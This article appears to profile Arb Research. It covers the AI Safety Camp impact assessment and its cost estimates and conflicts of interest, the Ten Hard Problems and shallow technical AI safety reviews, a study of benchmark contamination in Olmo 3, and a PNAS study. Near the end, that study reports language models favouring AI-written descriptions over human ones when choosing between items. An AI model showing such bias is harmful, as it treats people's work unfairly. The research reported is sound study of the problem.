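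### Did AI Safety Camp produce new researchers?

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Its organisers hired Arb to find out what the camp had achieved. Holton and Yagudin published the result, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, on 23 January 2024. David Mathers and Patricia Lim collected the data.

Holton and Yagudin reasoned that the camp was too short to make anyone a much better researcher, so its main effect would be to bring in people who would otherwise have done something else. They surveyed participants from every camp and got replies from 24, about a tenth of the total. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading.

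People with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, so the team also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Not counting their camp projects, 21 of them first published on AI after the camp. Holton and Yagudin then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

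Holton estimated with 70% confidence that the true rate was 5–10%, based partly on judgment. In a sample of 101, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 4% to 15%. The study also had no comparison group, such as rejected applicants, so the figure depends on how the researchers interpreted each career. If none of the people who did not answer the survey had changed course, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

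To estimate the cost per new researcher, Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the range the organisers had proposed. In the pessimistic case, the camp spends $300,000 and 5% of participants become researchers, so each of the five costs $60,000. If 10% become researchers, the figure falls to $30,000. With a $60,000 budget, the cost is $12,000 each at the 5% rate and $6,000 at the 10% rate.

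The summary quotes only the two middle figures, which AI Safety Camp's organisers repeated in a fundraising post announcing one new researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. The full range is much wider, and with the 1.6% rate it would run from about $37,000 to $187,000. By comparison, Holton and Yagudin estimated that a year's training grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many AI safety researchers, costs $53,000 on average. The camp looks cheaper than this in three of their four estimates, but not in the pessimistic one. They also compared the cost of a new researcher with that of an existing one, about $80,000 a year, but the figure they used for the new researcher, about $40,000, matches none of their four estimates.

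The report also contains two small errors. It lists the number of people who called the camp pivotal as four in one place and five in another, and it gives 48 out of 101 as 48.5% instead of 47.5%. Neither error affects the cost estimates, and the other percentages are correct.

### Who paid, and who had attended

Arb had two conflicts of interest. The camp's organisers paid for the study, and both of Arb's directors, Leech and Yagudin, had attended the camp.

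A note at the top of the report disclosed that the organisers had commissioned it. In a later edit, Arb disclosed a second conflict of interest, that both directors were alumni with friends in the community. It added that they and the organisers had been free to comment before publication. The fee became public only because a reader asked. In the comments under the Arb Research post, Holton declined to quote a price for similar work, and the next day the organiser Remmelt Ellen said the camp had paid $10,000.

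The edit describes Holton's investigation as independent, but Yagudin is the report's second author. The results also include Leech as a typical example of the researchers the camp had produced. The note doesn't mention that Leech had vetted applicants for the camp. The overlap probably had little effect on the main estimate of 7.9%, because that figure comes from later camps and Leech seems to have attended in 2018.

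It is harder to tell whether the payment influenced the result. One critic of the fundraising post objected that the assessment was not independent, but later decided this was not crucial. The organisers said they had wanted an honest answer, partly to test their own beliefs. Readers have some protection because the published report includes the pessimistic estimate and enough detail to recalculate it.

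### Objections and replies

Jan Kulveit argued that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be judged as a single programme. Holton agreed that the early camps were different and said this was why the main estimate used only three later ones, all held online. Leech added that the result probably doesn't generalise to the other camps.

That is a problem for the cost estimate, which applies the rate from those three camps to future ones. The camp grew from 32 participants in its fourth edition to 130 in its ninth. Someone who had assessed it for the Long-Term Future Fund thought its newer project leaders were much weaker than earlier ones, and so would not predict its future value from its past record.

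Ryan Kidd of MATS, a more selective mentoring programme, objected to comparing the cost of a new researcher with the cost of funding an existing one. Kidd thought the field's main shortage was of mentors, not money, so a funder couldn't just swap one for the other. He also thought Arb should have counted people who learned to lead projects at the camp. Holton accepted that programmes for different career stages complement each other, and said that counting new project leads was a good idea for a follow-up.

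In a reply to another reader, Holton estimated that $1 million spent on the camp would buy 333 years of research, assuming that each new researcher cost $30,000 and contributed ten years of work. Joel Becker pointed out that the model Holton was comparing this with discounts future work by 20% a year, so even an endless career counts as only five years. Within hours, Holton cut the estimate to about 75 years and said the real number would be even lower.

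The critic of the fundraising post made a deeper objection, that a few researchers may produce most of a field's value, which would make the number of new researchers a poor measure of the camp's value. Holton and Yagudin had chosen not to judge the quality of anyone's research because they thought it too difficult. The organiser Linda Linsefors replied that Arb would interview the camp's most successful alumni for a second report. The camp found enough money to continue, and AI Safety Camp (2025) lists the projects from its tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025.

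### Ten hard problems

Arb's broadest review, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), covers research on ten problems listed by AI2050, a $125 million programme that Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund. AI2050 named them as problems that people must solve for AI to benefit society by 2050. They range from making AI more capable and reliable to managing its effects on jobs, war and people's sense of purpose. Schmidt Futures, the couple's philanthropic organisation, is one of Arb's clients, so it may have commissioned the review.

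Leech, Yagudin, Alexander Briand and Aleksandr Zhuravlev, all of Arb, analysed the ten problems. Simson Garfinkel, a computer scientist at BasisTech, wrote the introduction and conclusion and edited the rest. The paper distinguishes assurance, which means preventing harm from AI that works badly, from alignment, which means preventing harm from AI that works well but pursues the wrong goals. According to the paper, progress is most certain on capabilities and applications, where companies already have reason to invest, while the other problems have too little money and too few people.

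The review covers research up to January 2023 but came out in February 2024. It warns that many of its claims about AI's limitations might be out of date within a year or two, and part of that time had already passed by publication.

### The shallow reviews

Arb based its shallow reviews on what researchers were already doing. The first, published in 2023, had about 200 links. The 2024 edition had about 300, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) had about 800. Arb estimated that the field was growing by around 20% a year, which would have raised the count from 300 to only 360, so most of the increase in 2025 came from searching harder.

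The $5,000 grant from Open Philanthropy funded an update of the 2023 review, presumably the 2024 edition. The grant was half of what the camp paid for its assessment, and would cover about two and a half weeks of a researcher's salary at $100,000 a year. The foundation, by then called Coefficient Giving, also funded the 2025 edition. It funds some of the research covered in the review, and this is disclosed in the entries.

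Tomáš Gavenčiak of Charles University in Prague was a co-author in 2025, and Leech wrote a companion essay of about 6,000 words. To find material, the team collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, as well as papers by about 120 known researchers, posts from two online forums and a year of Twitter. A language model removed irrelevant links and suggested a category for each of the others, which people then went through. In one place Arb Research says it kept about 800 of more than 3,000 links, and in another about 700 of more than 2,000.

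The team sorted the links into roughly 70 research agendas, which it defined loosely as groups of work with similar methods, aims or leaders. It recorded how each agenda was supposed to make AI safer, who worked on it, and who had criticised it. It also guessed at each agenda's assumptions about how hard the alignment problem is. For instance, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, an entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), covers attempts to supervise strong AI models with weaker ones and estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time people work on this.

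Arb called the reviews shallow because its staff were not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. The 2025 edition leaves out misuse, policy, security and general tests of ability. Arb admitted that the edition also favours work that is already clear enough to write up. Ten friends in the field read the draft, and Arb asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

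The review contains some errors. AE Studio, a company whose research it covers, complained that three of the company's outputs had correct links but invented titles. The review also listed a critique of AE Studio's work that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder for a link. The commenter blamed a language model and wondered how many other sections had the same problem. When another reader asked about AI assistance, the authors replied that they had written the review entirely themselves and had listed their uses of language models, which included extracting details from papers and final formatting. Either step could have produced the false titles. The review is a good way to find papers, but its descriptions are worth checking against the papers themselves.

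Other readers pointed out missing work, including a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Arb had invited such corrections and was considering replacing the annual edition with a continuously updated one.

### Flattering results and leaked questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. In 2024, Leech and colleagues published Arb's first criticism of benchmarks, *Questionable practices in machine learning*, which lists more than forty ways, short of fraud, to make results look better than they are. Leech and Garfinkel had already described some of these practices in the history section of *Ten Hard Problems*. For example, researchers often compare a carefully tuned new method with a less tuned older one, or don't report how much their results vary between runs.

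In 2026 Arb studied test contamination, which can happen without anyone cheating. If a model's training data contains the test questions, a high score may show only that the model has seen them before. Developers search their data for matching text, but that misses questions that reappear in other words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) calls these semantic duplicates and includes any training example where learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. Leech proposed the original research question, helped design the experiments and arranged the funding, while Nandi Schoots of the University of Oxford managed the project.

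The researchers chose Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They searched 1% of the data from its first stage of training and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. Software turned each text into a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. A language model then judged up to 100 of the closest matches for each test question in each of five datasets, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs the first model had flagged.

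The team found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a programming competition site. All the standard filters together would have removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones. The team also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since removed those copies.

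The MBPP result is less surprising than it sounds because some exercises are routine. One asks for a program that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written. The CodeForces figure depends on how often the judges were wrong. When the researchers checked 190 pairs by hand, they found that the first judge had wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, 100 unrelated texts would almost always include at least one false alarm, so the figure depends heavily on the second check. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because the first judge also missed many real duplicates.

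### What the duplicates did to scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half. They trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half, with worked answers written by a stronger model, then tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether it had learned anything more general. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

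| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Reworded copies: trained half / other half | Related benchmark, before and after reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning puzzles) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, training on half the questions raised scores on the other half just as much, while scores on the related benchmark barely changed. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the model got better at one benchmark but not at similar tasks. But the related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 was close to guessing, so the flat score is weak evidence of this. Rewording hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and the heaviest rewording lowered the score to 28%. On MBPP, the score on the related benchmark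 rose by almost 12 points, which looks like real learning.

The team also trained the model on similar texts that were not duplicates, found no comparable gain, and concluded that duplication rather than similarity had raised the scores. The evidence is weak for MuSR because Olmo's data contained no puzzles of that type, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rewording particular questions from the effect of practising the same kind of puzzle.

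A final experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP were real duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each question. The researchers trained three small models on 10,000 examples each, including four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without copies got worse.

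This amount of duplication is realistic for a single MBPP question, but less so for MuSR, which had no natural duplicates. With 125 questions copied at once, MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the training data. The study therefore shows that reworded questions can inflate a score, but it does not measure how much they inflate the scores of leading models, whose training data is secret. The researchers warned against concluding that the study debunks AI's abilities, and described benchmark gains as partly shallow but not illusory.

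### AI bias and *The Scaling Era*

In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films. A person had described one item in each pair, and a language model had described the other. The models favoured the AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. Leech was not an author, but Gavenčiak and Peli Grietzer were, and both later worked on the semantic duplicates study.

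Leech co-wrote *The Scaling Era* (Stripe Press) with Patel, the lead author. The book is an oral history of recent AI, built from Patel's podcast interviews with researchers and company leaders.

### Has Arb moved away from forecasting?

Arb's publications have moved towards AI. Its best-known projects of 2022 were about forecasting, while its main technical paper of 2026 is about AI tests. The 2026 plans listed in Longterm Wiki's copy of Arb's homepage are all about AI.

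Arb worked on AI from the start. Its notice in *Who's hiring?* lists AI risk among the subjects of its first six months, and the research for *Ten Hard Problems* was largely done by early 2023. Forecasting also continued, since Metaculus launched its series based on Arb's questions in March 2024, two months after the camp assessment. Forecasting and AI overlap too, since Karnofsky wanted the science fiction scores for an argument about AI. Most of Arb's projects in 2024 and 2025 were private, so clients may still be buying as much forecasting as before.
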